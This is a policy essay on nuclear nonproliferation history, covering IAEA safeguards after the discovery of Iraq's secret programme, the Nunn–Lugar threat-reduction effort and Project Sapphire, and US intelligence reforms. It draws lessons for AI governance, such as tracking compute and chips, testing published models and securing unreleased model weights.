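A plant that starts the year with 100 kg of uranium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg should end with 105 kg. If inspectors measure 104 kg, the operator has to explain the missing kilogram, which may be due to measurement error, residue in the pipes or theft. Cameras and seals help show whether anyone moved material between visits.

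Richard Hooper, who managed the later reforms, explained in an article for the IAEA (2003) that this system was weak because inspectors assumed a country's first declaration was complete and checked only whether it was correct. A declaration is correct if the listed material is where the government says it is, and complete if the country has no other nuclear material. The agreements gave the IAEA the right to check both.

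The IAEA could ask for a "special inspection" of an unlisted site, but it had never done so, according to Jay Davis and David Kay, who both served on the inspection teams in Iraq. They write in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that no government had ever asked the IAEA for a special inspection there or given it data that would justify one. The experts who designed nuclear safeguards had expected national intelligence services to spot secret plants, for example with satellites, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1994). But the IAEA's directors had a policy of not working with intelligence services, so the inspectors had no regular way to receive what those services found.

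### Iraq's programme under inspection

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and declared two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store at its Tuwaitha research centre. These facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site (Thorne, 1992, *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*). Inspectors had no routine access to the rest.

In 1981, Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor at Tuwaitha. Iraqi officials later told inspectors that the attack led them to start enriching uranium in secret. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 from less than 1% in natural uranium to more than 90% in the material Iraq wanted for a bomb. In 1982, scientists at Tuwaitha began working on an electromagnetic method that the United States had used in the Second World War. In this method, a machine called a calutron fires a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of the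 lighter uranium-235 ions more sharply, so they land in a different place from the heavier ions.

The method uses a lot of electricity, which Iraq had, and Iraqi scientists could start from unclassified American data. Any research laboratory could buy the parts without a special licence. The largest parts were the iron cores of the magnets. Iraq's state electricity company ordered rough castings for these from a European foundry, to specifications chosen to avoid suspicion, and Iraqi workshops finished them. Most specialists considered the method obsolete. Davis and Kay call the failure to consider it a major error by intelligence services, the IAEA and independent experts.

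Iraq then moved from laboratory work to an industrial plant at Tarmiya, 45 km north of Baghdad. The plant had no visible air defences or rows of fences, although the army had closed off the surrounding area. Its electricity came through an underground line. The main building had room for 70 separators, but only eight were running when the war began. Davis and Kay estimate that at full capacity the plant could have made 15 to 30 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. Iraq declared a total output of only about 600 grams, enriched to an average of 4%. A second plant built to the same plans stood unfinished at Ash Sharqat, in the north. Davis and Kay put the value of the whole programme at perhaps $5-10 billion, and its staff at 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers.

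Iraq also cheated inside the buildings that inspectors visited. Its scientists secretly separated about six grams of plutonium, far less than the kilograms needed for a bomb. Half came from a fuel bundle intended only for display, and half from fuel that the IAEA had agreed to exempt from inspection. Outside those buildings, Iraq held nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported, some of it bought from Brazil, Niger and Portugal.

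The accounting was reliable for most of what Iraq had listed. When inspectors returned in May 1991, they quickly found most of the declared material, including some that Iraqi staff had buried in farmland during the bombing. The IAEA had not known about what Iraq had not declared, and governments with strong suspicions had not shared them, as the IAEA complained in 1997.

### How inspectors uncovered it

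In April 1991, UN Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to declare all its nuclear weapons material and facilities, and gave inspectors far wider rights than they had under any ordinary agreement. Iraq declared on 18 April that it had nothing to report. Nine days later it sent a list that left out Tarmiya, Ash Sharqat and the weapons design sites.

The first team found wrecked buildings at Tuwaitha, already stripped of equipment. Iraqi officials said the plant at Tarmiya made electrical transformers. But the site had a 175-megawatt substation, and the buildings contained rows of identical electrical cabinets, which made little sense in a transformer factory.

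Three further pieces of evidence came from outside the IAEA. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up and moving large metal discs. A defector who said he was an electrical engineer described a huge electromagnetic enrichment project. Veterans of the American wartime programme studied the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya. Together with the odd power supply, this evidence made a strong case that the discs were magnets.

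On 23 June, a second team tried to inspect a military camp where Iraq had taken the equipment. Guards kept the inspectors out for three days, by which time the camp was empty. On 28 June, the team arrived unannounced at another camp, near Fallujah. Guards again refused entry, but inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Colleagues drove around the camp and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men fired at them.

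Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme on 7 July, and the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement on 18 July, according to the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991). Iraq still denied that it had tried to design a bomb. In September, acting on intelligence, inspectors searched two buildings in Baghdad and found design calculations, payrolls and purchasing records. Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for four days before letting them leave with copies. The team brought about 70,000 pages to Vienna.

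These inspectors had advantages that inspectors elsewhere lacked. Iraq had just lost a war and was under sanctions, and the Security Council intervened when officials blocked a search. Even so, Iraq managed to hide things from them several times. According to the Acronym Institute, the IAEA had mapped and dismantled the programme by 1998 and found no sign that Iraq had ever produced a weapon. The IAEA's findings proved much more accurate than the 2002 US intelligence judgement that Iraq had restarted the programme.

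### New tools and new legal powers

The first changes needed no new law. In 1991, the IAEA's Board told the director general to check whether South Africa's first declaration was complete. South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. Its officials opened old operating records and cooperated extensively throughout, and the check eventually succeeded. In 1992, inspectors applied the same approach to North Korea and found that their own data did not match its declaration. North Korea was helpful at first but cooperated less as the problems emerged. Eleven years later, inspectors still could not say whether the declaration was complete.

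Inspectors used much the same method in both cases. A mismatch can show that a declaration is wrong, but to find out what is missing, inspectors may need records, interviews and visits that a government has no legal duty to allow.

Environmental sampling began in Iraq, where inspectors who could not take ordinary samples from a bombed plant wiped surfaces with cotton towels instead, according to the IAEA. Nuclear plants shed tiny particles even when workers clean carefully, and laboratories can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium. The IAEA says analysis of a single particle can indicate how enriched the uranium is, whether it has been in a reactor, what process it went through and how old it is. If a government says a plant has only made reactor fuel at 4% enrichment, a particle enriched to 90% contradicts that claim.

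In 1993, the IAEA began a wider reform called Programme 93+2, which it hoped to finish in two years. Staff separated the measures that existing agreements already allowed from those that needed new legal powers. Sampling was already allowed, and inspectors began using it routinely in 1996.

The second group became the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997. A country that adopts the Protocol must report on its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste. It must also report on related research and on the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at short notice and take samples elsewhere when they consider it necessary.

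With these powers, inspectors could have visited the three-quarters of Tuwaitha that they did not routinely see. The powers might have helped less at Tarmiya, because inspectors would have needed a reason to ask about it. Iraq had not declared it as a nuclear site, and the equipment was too ordinary to appear in most export reports.

The IAEA tried to produce such reasons by changing how it assessed evidence. It used to draw conclusions one plant at a time, but now a team reviews each country as a whole, comparing the government's declarations with inspection results, trade data, scientific papers, news reports, satellite images and information from other governments. For example, the team checks whether a country's uranium production and imports match what its declared reactors and plants could use. Iraq's 400 tonnes might have failed that check if the sellers had reported their exports.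 The team also considers every plausible route to bomb material, which should make it harder to dismiss an old method as obsolete. Hooper describes the resulting reports as the first systematic record of the reasons for the IAEA's conclusions.

In return, countries can face fewer routine checks once the IAEA is satisfied that they have no undeclared material. For instance, the target time for detecting a diversion of plutonium in spent fuel rises from three months to a year.

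| Tool | What it can detect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Material accounting | Listed material that has gone missing | Cannot detect material that nobody listed |
| Swipe sampling | Traces of undeclared enrichment or plutonium work | Inspectors must be able to reach the place |
| Additional Protocol visits | Hidden work on nuclear sites and at related mines, laboratories and factories | Applies only where a country has accepted it |
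| Satellite images | Construction, excavation and vehicle movements | Cannot show most of what happens indoors |
| Intelligence from governments | The location and purpose of a hidden site | May be wrong, selective or withheld |
| Review of the whole country | Mismatches between imports, research and declared plants | Needs further access to settle what a mismatch means |

### What stayed weak

The Protocol is voluntary, and countries joined slowly. By April 2003, the Board had approved 78 protocols, but only 32 were in force. At the end of 2024, 47 countries had a comprehensive agreement but no Protocol, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. By the IAEA's count, 144 of the 191 countries with safeguards agreements had a Protocol in force on 30 June 2025, and 138 of those 144 had comprehensive agreements.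 Guinea and Somalia joined in 2026, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

Joining also does not establish whether a country has hidden material. For 2025, the IAEA concluded for only 75 countries that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It was still evaluating another 63 that had both agreements in force.

These gaps soon mattered a great deal in Iran. In August 2002, an exiled opposition group revealed an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. The Washington Institute pointed out that because Iran had not accepted the Protocol, inspectors had the same limited rights there as in prewar Iraq. Five years after the Board approved its new powers, the IAEA still could not use them in one of the countries where it needed them most. In *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, Roberts examined the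 four most prominent cases of illicit nuclear activity and found that the agency appeared to meet its formal detection deadlines in all four while the illegal work continued.

A government can also withdraw access it has granted. Iran agreed to apply the Protocol under a 2015 deal with major powers and stopped in 2021, after the United States had left the deal. Since the US and Israeli strikes of June 2025, Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, and its stock of highly enriched uranium remains unaccounted for, as The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports. Iran argues that inspectors' findings would reach the United States and could guide further attacks. It has other motives for keeping inspectors away, but the post-1991 reforms do have a related drawback. The IAEA now needs information from governments that may be planning to attack the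 country it inspects, and that country has reason to suspect that those governments also get information from the IAEA.

North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2009, and the IAEA now watches it mainly by satellite. Satellite monitoring allowed the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, to report in November 2026 that North Korea had extended an enrichment plant, but it cannot measure the uranium inside. In the same month, The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* described a proposed arrangement for Saudi Arabia, which has not signed the Protocol. Inspectors would get access with as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites, so this kind of access would not have uncovered Tarmiya.

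The reforms greatly improved what inspectors can find in countries that give them access. In 2025, the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 inspections and other field checks, took nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The effect on the spread of nuclear weapons is less clear. Only nine countries have them, which Carl Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, attributes mostly to governments deciding that they did not want a bomb. Inspections help such governments reassure their neighbours, but a government that cheats patiently can still succeed.

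### What could take the place of sampling for AI

The AI laws of the European Union and the American states have the same weakness as nuclear safeguards before 1991. The laws rely on companies' own declarations, and no agency has the job of looking for what those declarations leave out.

Electricity was an early clue for inspectors at Tarmiya, and large training runs also need a lot of it. If each of the ten thousand chips in a four-month run of 10^26 operations draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the run needs 15 megawatts, less than a tenth of the capacity of Tarmiya's substation. An electricity company would notice a new customer of that size but could not tell a secret training run from ordinary cloud computing. Electricity use also becomes a weaker signal as training methods improve. If the computation needed falls sixfold a year, training an equally capable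 model in four months would take about 400 kilowatts two years later. Running a copy of Kimi K3 on twenty chips takes only about 30 kilowatts.

**Chip purchases** allow something closer to material accounting, because a chip, unlike a model, cannot be copied. Several proposals in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) treat advanced chips as the counterpart of bomb material. A regulator could multiply the number of chips a company has by their speed to get its total computing capacity, then ask how the company had used it. A company with 50,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, could do about 1.6 x 10^27 operations in a year. An undeclared run of 10^26 operations would use only about 6% of that, which the company could pass off as idle time, failed experiments or work for customers. The regulator would need detailed logs to tell the difference. A group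 that rented chips for a few weeks would not appear in the purchase records.

**Tests of published models** are the nearest match to a nuclear inspector's cotton swipe. CAISI didn't need Z.ai's permission to download and test GLM-5.2, so it had more freedom than a nuclear inspector has. Such tests can contradict a developer's account of what its model can do. They are much worse for checking how much computation went into the model, because a surprisingly good result may come from a better training method. They also provide no information about unpublished models or privately held altered copies.

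A review that combined all three with staff testimony and cloud companies' records would be stronger than one that relied on a single source, just as combining sources strengthened the IAEA's reviews. It could work reasonably well for large companies, which regulators already know and whose data centres are easy to spot.

Nuclear inspection methods would do little to find copies of an AI model. Material accounting works because uranium removed from a plant leaves a shortfall in the plant's inventory. When someone copies a model's weights, the original file stays in place and the owner's inventory still balances. Copying also leaves no residue that identifies the file, and a perfect copy contains no record of where it has been. The server that supplied a download may log the recipient's internet address, but the recipient can pass the file on by hard drive. An inspector who found one copy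 could not calculate how many others existed.

The comparison with the IAEA is also most open to criticism here. The agency has a complete list of countries, each with a territory and a government that inspectors can question and the Board can report to the Security Council. A regulator looking for misuse of a published model has no complete list of users, and most users have no duty to declare anything, so it cannot judge whether declarations are complete. Critics cited by Hatz make the related points that AI is hard to detect and that many private groups develop it.

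An AI agency would waste its time sending inspectors to look for copied model files, but it could look for other evidence, as nuclear inspectors did in Iraq. Traces of nuclear material were only part of what exposed Iraq's programme. Inspectors also relied on a power supply too large for its stated purpose, a defector, a convoy of trucks, and files of invoices and payrolls. A group that uses a downloaded model to attack a power grid or make a weapon also has to recruit people, rent computers and buy equipment, and some of those people may talk. An agency following these leads would need to work more like a police force or an intelligence service than an inspectorate.

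## The Nunn–Lugar programme: securing weapons, material and scientists at the source

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it left weapons and material in new states whose governments could barely afford to guard them. Unlike Iraq, which had hidden its nuclear work from inspectors, these governments would mostly accept help. The United States paid to destroy, remove or protect the weapons and material where they were, before anyone could steal or buy them. This strategy of security at the source was the basis of the Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) programme, often called Nunn–Lugar after Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, the senators who proposed it.

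### A nuclear arsenal in four countries

The Soviet Union had about 30,000 nuclear weapons and an estimated 40,000 tons of chemical weapons, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), which carries out the Pentagon's part of the programme. When the country broke up in December 1991, its long-range nuclear missiles were in Russia and three other new states. *Avoiding Armageddon* (Glenn, 2016) counts 72 in Belarus, more than 100 in Kazakhstan and nearly 200 in Ukraine.

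The United States had mainly monitored missiles and weapons plants, which satellites could photograph, and knew much less about stored bomb material. In the summer of 1993, Russia's atomic energy minister revealed that the country had up to 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, far more than US analysts had thought, according to the National Security Archive (2014), a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

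The Soviet government had protected this material mainly through secrecy and fear. *Controlling Nuclear Anarchy* (Siegel, 1997), a student paper on US intelligence, explains that the government kept nuclear plants in closed cities, watched the staff and punished theft severely. The system depended on a strong police state and decent pay, and both disappeared. In July 1994, the US embassy in Moscow reported that workers at Russia's two nuclear weapons laboratories had gone three months without wages, which made theft more likely.

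In November 1991, before the Soviet Union had fully broken up, Congress allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million of its budget on destroying Soviet weapons, moving them safely and preventing their spread. The Senate vote was 86 to 8, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*. Opponents called the money foreign aid. Some also argued that if Americans paid to dismantle old Soviet weapons, Moscow could spend what it saved on new ones.

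### What the money bought

American contractors and equipment helped the four countries cut up missiles, blow up or fill in silos, and scrap submarines and bombers. The promise of this assistance helped persuade Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to give up all the nuclear weapons on their territory. DTRA's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) gives the totals at the end of May 2013, shortly before most of the work in Russia stopped.

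| Item | Number around 1994 | Removed by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads (deactivated) | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Intercontinental missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 | 652 |
| Mobile missile launchers | 442 | 197 | 359 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 | 748 |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 40 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 155 |

In the first row, DTRA counts a warhead as deactivated when the programme destroys the missile that carried it. The warhead itself may still exist, in storage in Russia, so securing stored warheads was the other large part of the work. The programme improved security at 24 warhead storage sites, paid for more than 600 shipments of warheads to safer storage or to dismantling plants, and replaced paper inventories with electronic ones.

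The US Energy Department ran a parallel effort to secure uranium and plutonium. It cost about $6.4 billion between 1993 and 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015). Much of the work was basic, such as at one plant in Kazakhstan, where American experts helped install scales, barcodes, accounting software, alarms and detectors at the gates. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that security at Russian nuclear sites had improved but that it was uncertain whether the upgrades would last.

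As part of the effort, Russia diluted highly enriched uranium from dismantled warheads and sold it as fuel for American power stations over 20 years, under a contract signed in January 1994. This had no net cost to US taxpayers. The programme's largest chemical weapons project, a plant at Shchuch'ye, cost roughly $1 billion, and the United States paid most of it. Workers there began destroying about 5,450 tonnes of nerve agent in 2009.

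By 2012, Congress had provided more than $13 billion for all this work across the Defense, Energy and State departments. Spending in the 2013 budget year was about $1.65 billion, some of which by then went to projects in Africa, Asia and the Middle East.

### Project Sapphire

The best-known operation removed about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium from the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan. Ulba had made fuel for a secret class of Soviet submarine, and some of the uranium stayed in a storeroom after the work ended. Staff recorded the quantities in handwritten ledgers, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant*. After 1991 the plant's Russian orders stopped, and its employees went months without pay.

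Kassenova (2022) explains in *Project Sapphire* that Kazakhstan's government had decided against nuclear weapons and wanted a safe buyer for the material. In September 1993 the plant's director, Vitaly Mette, arranged a discreet meeting with Andy Weber, an American diplomat. Mette mentioned uranium but didn't say how much there was. In December a messenger handed Weber a note that read "U235, 90 percent, 600 kilos", which is enough uranium for about 20 bombs.

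The State Department urgently asked for more information, but US officials then took no further action for a month. They were busy with Ukraine and North Korea, and nobody had ever arranged such a transfer. In February 1994 Kazakhstan's president agreed to let an American expert see the uranium. Weber and an engineer from Oak Ridge National Laboratory visited in March and found it behind an antique-looking padlock, according to RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire*. Laboratory tests confirmed the enrichment. Some US officials would have preferred Russia to take the uranium back, but Russian leaders showed no interest.

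In October, three C-5 transport planes brought a team of 31 people with their own heaters, generators and food. The uranium was in metal chunks, oxide pellets, fuel rods mixed with beryllium, contaminated graphite and production waste. The material weighed about 2,200 kg in total and was held in 1,032 containers. The technicians worked twelve hours a day, six days a week, and repacked it all into 448 shipping drums between 14 October and 11 November.

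DTRA's *Project Sapphire After Action Report* praises the technicians' skill but criticizes almost everything else. Members of the team discussed classified details in the hotel and on open telephone lines. The order for the return journey called for five aircraft, but only three reached Turkey, and no duty officer could explain where the others were. Bad weather and mechanical faults delayed the departure by several days. Trucks then carried the drums of uranium to the airport at night over black ice, and two planes flew them to Delaware on 20 and 21 November, refuelling in the air three times.

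The price is uncertain because neither government has confirmed it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports estimates of $10 million to $20 million in cash and goods, including 102 computers, eight pursuit cars and medical supplies. If the material was enough for 20 bombs, that is $500,000 to $1 million per bomb. The figure of 20 assumes the buyer could process the material. About 90% of it was mixed with beryllium and a binding agent, and Kazakh experts said that only about 5% was pure enough to use directly. American and Kazakh records contradict a Russian official's claim that Ulba could have held no more than 194 kg.

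The United States learned of the uranium from the people who held it, who came forward because they expected a fair deal. No inspector or satellite had found it. Kassenova argues that the operation also made Kazakh officials more willing to tell Americans about other dangers, including spent fuel containing tons of plutonium and poorly guarded collections of dangerous germs. Perry, the US defence secretary, warned at the time that the conditions might have been unique. Kazakhstan wanted the uranium gone, Russia did not object, and the whole stock was in one building.

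### Grants for weapons scientists

Governments could not lock up knowledge as they could weapons material. In late 1992, the United States, Japan, the European Union and Russia founded the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow to pay former weapons scientists for civilian research. A similar centre in Ukraine followed a year later. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Moscow centre awarded $836.5 million through 2,702 projects, about $220 million of it from the United States, and supported more than 70,000 scientists. That averages about $12,000 per person in total, a modest sum that could still matter a lot to someone who was no longer being paid. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency takes credit for civilian jobs for only 22,000 scientists, which suggests that officials used words such as "supported" and "employed" loosely.

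The Energy Department's own scheme, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, began in 1994 and did worse. It paired Russian institutes with American laboratories and companies to create lasting commercial jobs. GAO found in 1999 that the American laboratories had spent nearly half of the money and that the institutes had received only about a third, after Russian taxes and fees. The scheme had not yet produced a commercial success. In later reviews, GAO found that the department had overstated its results. The department's total of more than 16,770 scientists included people who had never worked on weapons, according to FEDweek.

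It is hard to tell whether the grants stopped anyone from selling secrets. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, wrote that few Russian weapons specialists had done so, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen. That is encouraging, but the grants may not be the reason, since many specialists found other ways to earn a living. About 300 scientists from the main Soviet biological weapons organization had emigrated, according to a Pentagon adviser quoted in Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*, and nobody knew how many had gone to countries that might want such weapons. A former laboratory director recalled offering his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992 because he was desperate for work.

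The best causal evidence comes from a private programme in which the financier George Soros gave grants to more than 28,000 Soviet scientists shortly after the Soviet Union collapsed, using a formula to decide who was eligible. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017) compared scientists just above the cut-off with those just below it, who should otherwise have been similar. Near the cut-off, a grant more than doubled scientists' publications and made them significantly more likely to stay in science. So even small payments can keep researchers in their profession when other funding has vanished. But Soros did not target weapons scientists, and those who stayed in science could still have worked for a foreign weapons programme.

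Paying scientists to stay in place can help sustain the weapons workforce that the programme was supposed to redirect. Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian weapons institutes told GAO that the Energy Department's money helped them recruit and retain younger staff.

The grants were also aimed mainly at scientists who might move abroad. Parrish and Robinson (2000) pointed out that expertise increasingly leaked through teaching. In 1998, for example, Russia closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. A scientist with a steady salary could still pass on knowledge in a lecture room. (Private suppliers such as the network of the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan did not need Soviet scientists at all.)

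### Slow spending and closed doors

Before American teams could start work, the Pentagon had to agree on policy with other departments, and US negotiators had to sign an "umbrella agreement" with each country covering customs, taxes and the legal status of American staff. Many members of Congress had expected a faster start. Mistrust and Russian secrecy slowed the talks through 1992 and 1993, when the danger was probably greatest, and spending rose sharply only in the mid-1990s.

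American contracting rules required proof that Russians were using the equipment as intended, so US officials asked to visit the sites. Russia refused them entry to many parts of its nuclear weapons complex. The United States therefore could not tell how well Russia protected the material there, and some of the least secure stocks may have been in places the programme never reached.

Nunn–Lugar was weakest on biological weapons. The Soviet biological weapons programme had employed an estimated 60,000 people at more than 50 sites at its peak. Russia never provided a full list of the sites or the people, and kept several important military laboratories closed to Americans. Much of the joint research went through the Moscow science centre because the Pentagon could not reach agreements with the Russian ministries concerned.

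Results were much better outside Russia. The United States helped pay to destroy a large biological weapons factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan and decontaminate a testing ground in the Aral Sea. Some local governments had not known what the Soviet military had left behind, and they had little reason to protect its secrets.

By the 2010s Russia could pay for its own security and resented being treated as an aid recipient. Its officials complained that Americans could visit Russian sites while Russians had no similar rights in the United States. President Medvedev announced Russia's withdrawal from the Moscow science centre in August 2010. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* links this decision to the declining political influence of Russian scientists. The umbrella agreement lapsed in June 2013. Energy Department officials expected their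 work on nuclear material to continue, but Russia ended it in late 2014, after annexing Crimea.

By then the programme had finished much of its dismantling work, such as destroying submarines, which needed no upkeep once done. Guards, alarms and material accounting, however, need money and attention every year, and after 2014 the United States had few ways to check whether Russia was providing them.

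### Protecting AI models at the source

An AI developer's unreleased weights are the closest counterpart to the uranium at Ulba. Like the uranium, they are valuable, kept in known places, and much easier to guard than to find after a theft. Some of the programme's methods therefore carry over. Just as it moved warheads to fewer and safer sites, a developer can keep its weights on a few isolated servers. The developer can also limit how fast data leaves those servers, which works somewhat like a detector at a plant's gate. At 100 megabits a second, copying out a model the size of Kimi K3 (2.8 terabytes) would take about two and a half days, long enough for someone to notice.

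A buyout like Project Sapphire would be harder with an AI model. Suppose a small company with a dangerous unreleased model runs out of money, and a government offers to buy the model. Ulba no longer had the uranium once the planes left Kazakhstan, but the company could keep a copy of the weights after selling them, and so could any employee who had access. The government would be paying largely for a promise that no copies were kept, and would have to inspect the company's machines and question its staff to have any confidence in it.

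Retaining skilled staff matters for AI too, but a $12,000 grant would not influence well-paid researchers at a leading company. The Soviet experience is more relevant to failing companies, whose employees may lose their salaries while still holding passwords and copies of the training code. Keeping a few key people on salary until somebody has secured the weights would be cheap, but it would not stop the spread of methods that researchers have already published or taught to others.

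This strategy does not work for published weights. After Z.ai released GLM-5.2, no government could have bought back the copies, because anyone who sold one could download another. A government could pay a developer not to publish, but a rival might release an equally capable model a few months later, and other companies might build dangerous models in the hope of being paid to withhold them. By contrast, buying 600 kg of highly enriched uranium removed a real share of what a would-be bomb-maker could hope to find, because the material is so difficult to make.

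Paying for security is a practical problem even for unreleased models. The EU and state rules on securing weights leave the cost to the developer. A company with $20 million in revenue might build a model that a foreign intelligence service wants to steal, but be unable to afford protection against that service. The company would also bear only a small part of the harm if a theft led to attacks on other people.

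Governments have the same reason to pay for developers' security that Nunn and Lugar gave Congress, which is that the donor is protecting its own citizens. An old objection to Nunn–Lugar also applies, because a developer that saves money on security can spend it on training a more dangerous model. Governments could reduce this problem by providing a secure, shared data centre instead of cash, though the centre would itself be an attractive target. They would also need the right to inspect what they had paid for. A small domestic company might accept inspections in return for free protection. A Chinese developer, or the Chinese government, would have at least as many reasons to refuse American inspectors as Russia had in 2012, and would need the money much less than Russia did in 1992.

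## US intelligence: new centres for weapons proliferation and the failures that followed

Nunn–Lugar worked where the people holding weapons or material agreed to show them to Americans. The United States depended on the CIA and its other intelligence agencies to find out what others were hiding and who was trying to buy it. After 1991 the government repeatedly reorganized these agencies to deal with the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The agencies still gave no warning of India's nuclear tests in 1998, and in 2002 they reported that Iraq had weapons programmes that did not exist.

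### Watching the Soviet Union

For more than forty years, US intelligence agencies had a clear main target, the Soviet Union and its allies. In *Fighting Proliferation with Intelligence*, Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, describes how intelligence officers collected what Moscow tried to keep secret, above all the strength and plans of its armed forces, while policymakers worked to reduce the risk of war. Missile silos, submarines and tank divisions suited this work because they were large, stayed in service for years and showed up in satellite photographs.

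Tracking nuclear proliferation was a smaller job. *The Changing Proliferation Threat and the Intelligence Response* (2005), by the presidential commission on weapons of mass destruction (the WMD Commission), says intelligence agencies had needed to watch only a few governments, especially those friendly with Moscow, and knew the likely routes for nuclear material reasonably well. The agencies had some successes. American U-2 spy planes flying from Taiwan photographed a Chinese enrichment plant before China's first nuclear test in 1964, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Push to End Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Changes U.S. Spy Game*.

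By 1994, the newspaper reported, officers were watching run-down factories in poor countries, following ships and trying to intercept faxes between private companies. "Weapons proliferators don't come to many embassy cocktail parties," said James Woolsey, the CIA's director. Many of the goods also had innocent uses. Siegel points out that oil companies use the same kind of electronic device that triggers a nuclear bomb, so a sales record is of little use to an analyst who knows nothing about the buyer.

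### The Nonproliferation Center

The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991 pushed the CIA to change. According to Siegel, staff at the US Energy Department had found in early 1989 that Iraq was secretly buying nuclear parts, and urgently tried to tell the National Security Council, which advises the president. Their superiors, who knew that policymakers wanted a strong Iraq as a counterweight to Iran, dismissed the warning. Official estimates also put an Iraqi bomb at least ten years away.

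The CIA's new Nonproliferation Center was supposed to get such information to the right people. Siegel dates its founding to September 1991, while the Los Angeles Times gives 1989. The Center brought together analysts, who interpret information, and case officers, who recruit and run spies, though elsewhere in the CIA they mostly worked in separate departments. An analyst who noticed that a country had bought centrifuge casings but not motors could ask a case officer to find out who was selling it motors. The case officer could tell the analyst how far to trust a particular spy. The Center's director, Gordon Oehler, drew up a single list of targets for spies and for technical collection such as satellites.

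The Center had much less influence outside the CIA. Most of its staff came from the CIA and worked at its headquarters, and Oehler had no control over other agencies' budgets. Siegel concluded that it had brought more resources to the subject but had not been very effective at coordinating information. Pentagon officials complained that its work suited diplomats better than soldiers. A pilot has to know which building to bomb, and that can take more detailed intelligence than a diplomat needs to confront a foreign government.

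Sokolski was less critical, and thought the Center had done much to improve relations between intelligence officers and policymakers. But after nearly two years of work, the Center still had no finished strategy, partly because the government had not agreed on a definition of proliferation.

### The Counterproliferation Initiative

In December 1993 Les Aspin, the defence secretary, announced the Counterproliferation Initiative. Earlier policy had focused on nonproliferation. Aspin wanted the armed forces to prepare for cases where that failed, by buying better detectors, protective equipment and missile defences, and learning to destroy weapons in underground bunkers. American forces had already done some of this in the Gulf War, when they shot at incoming Scud missiles and bombed Iraqi weapons plants.

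Officials struggled to agree on what the new word "counterproliferation" covered. It could mean air strikes like Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor, or the inspections, diplomacy and export controls that governments already used. Sokolski counted nine descriptions of the problem from officials in the first six months of the Clinton administration, ranging from weapons of mass destruction to the circular "weapons of proliferation concern". In February 1994, National Security Council staff circulated an agreed definition. It made counterproliferation the Defense Department's share of the work against proliferation, with particular responsibility for protecting US forces.

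The dispute had practical effects because collectors cannot watch everything. Sokolski asked whether missing North Korea's purchase of a few night-vision goggles would be as bad as missing a crude drone that could get through American air defences. He preferred a test that Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official, had presented to the Senate in 1990. Under this test, a weapon deserves attention if it meets three conditions:

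- It lets another state do serious strategic harm to the United States or its friends without needing large numbers of weapons.
- The United States has no effective defence against it.
- Merely acquiring it could change other states' view of which country leads the region.

Advanced fighter jets would fail this test, since a country would need hundreds of them and American air defences could cope with them. An ordinary diesel submarine in the Persian Gulf might pass, because a country could use it to sink a major warship without being identified.

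### The Deutch Commission

Congress ordered a wider review of the government's organization in October 1996. Appointing the commission's members took 14 months, and their mandate ran out in June 1998, before they had finished. Congress revived the commission that autumn under the same chairman, John Deutch, a former CIA director. It reported in July 1999, after sending a questionnaire to every agency involved and holding about 125 meetings.

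In *The Deutch Commission Report* (1999), Spaulding, the commission's executive director, summarizes its findings. Many agencies worked on proliferation, but no single official had the authority to direct them. Nobody could identify all the money the government was spending on the problem. At least ten committees in the House of Representatives alone shared responsibility for it. In response to a questionnaire, the Justice Department said it had no specific proliferation mission.

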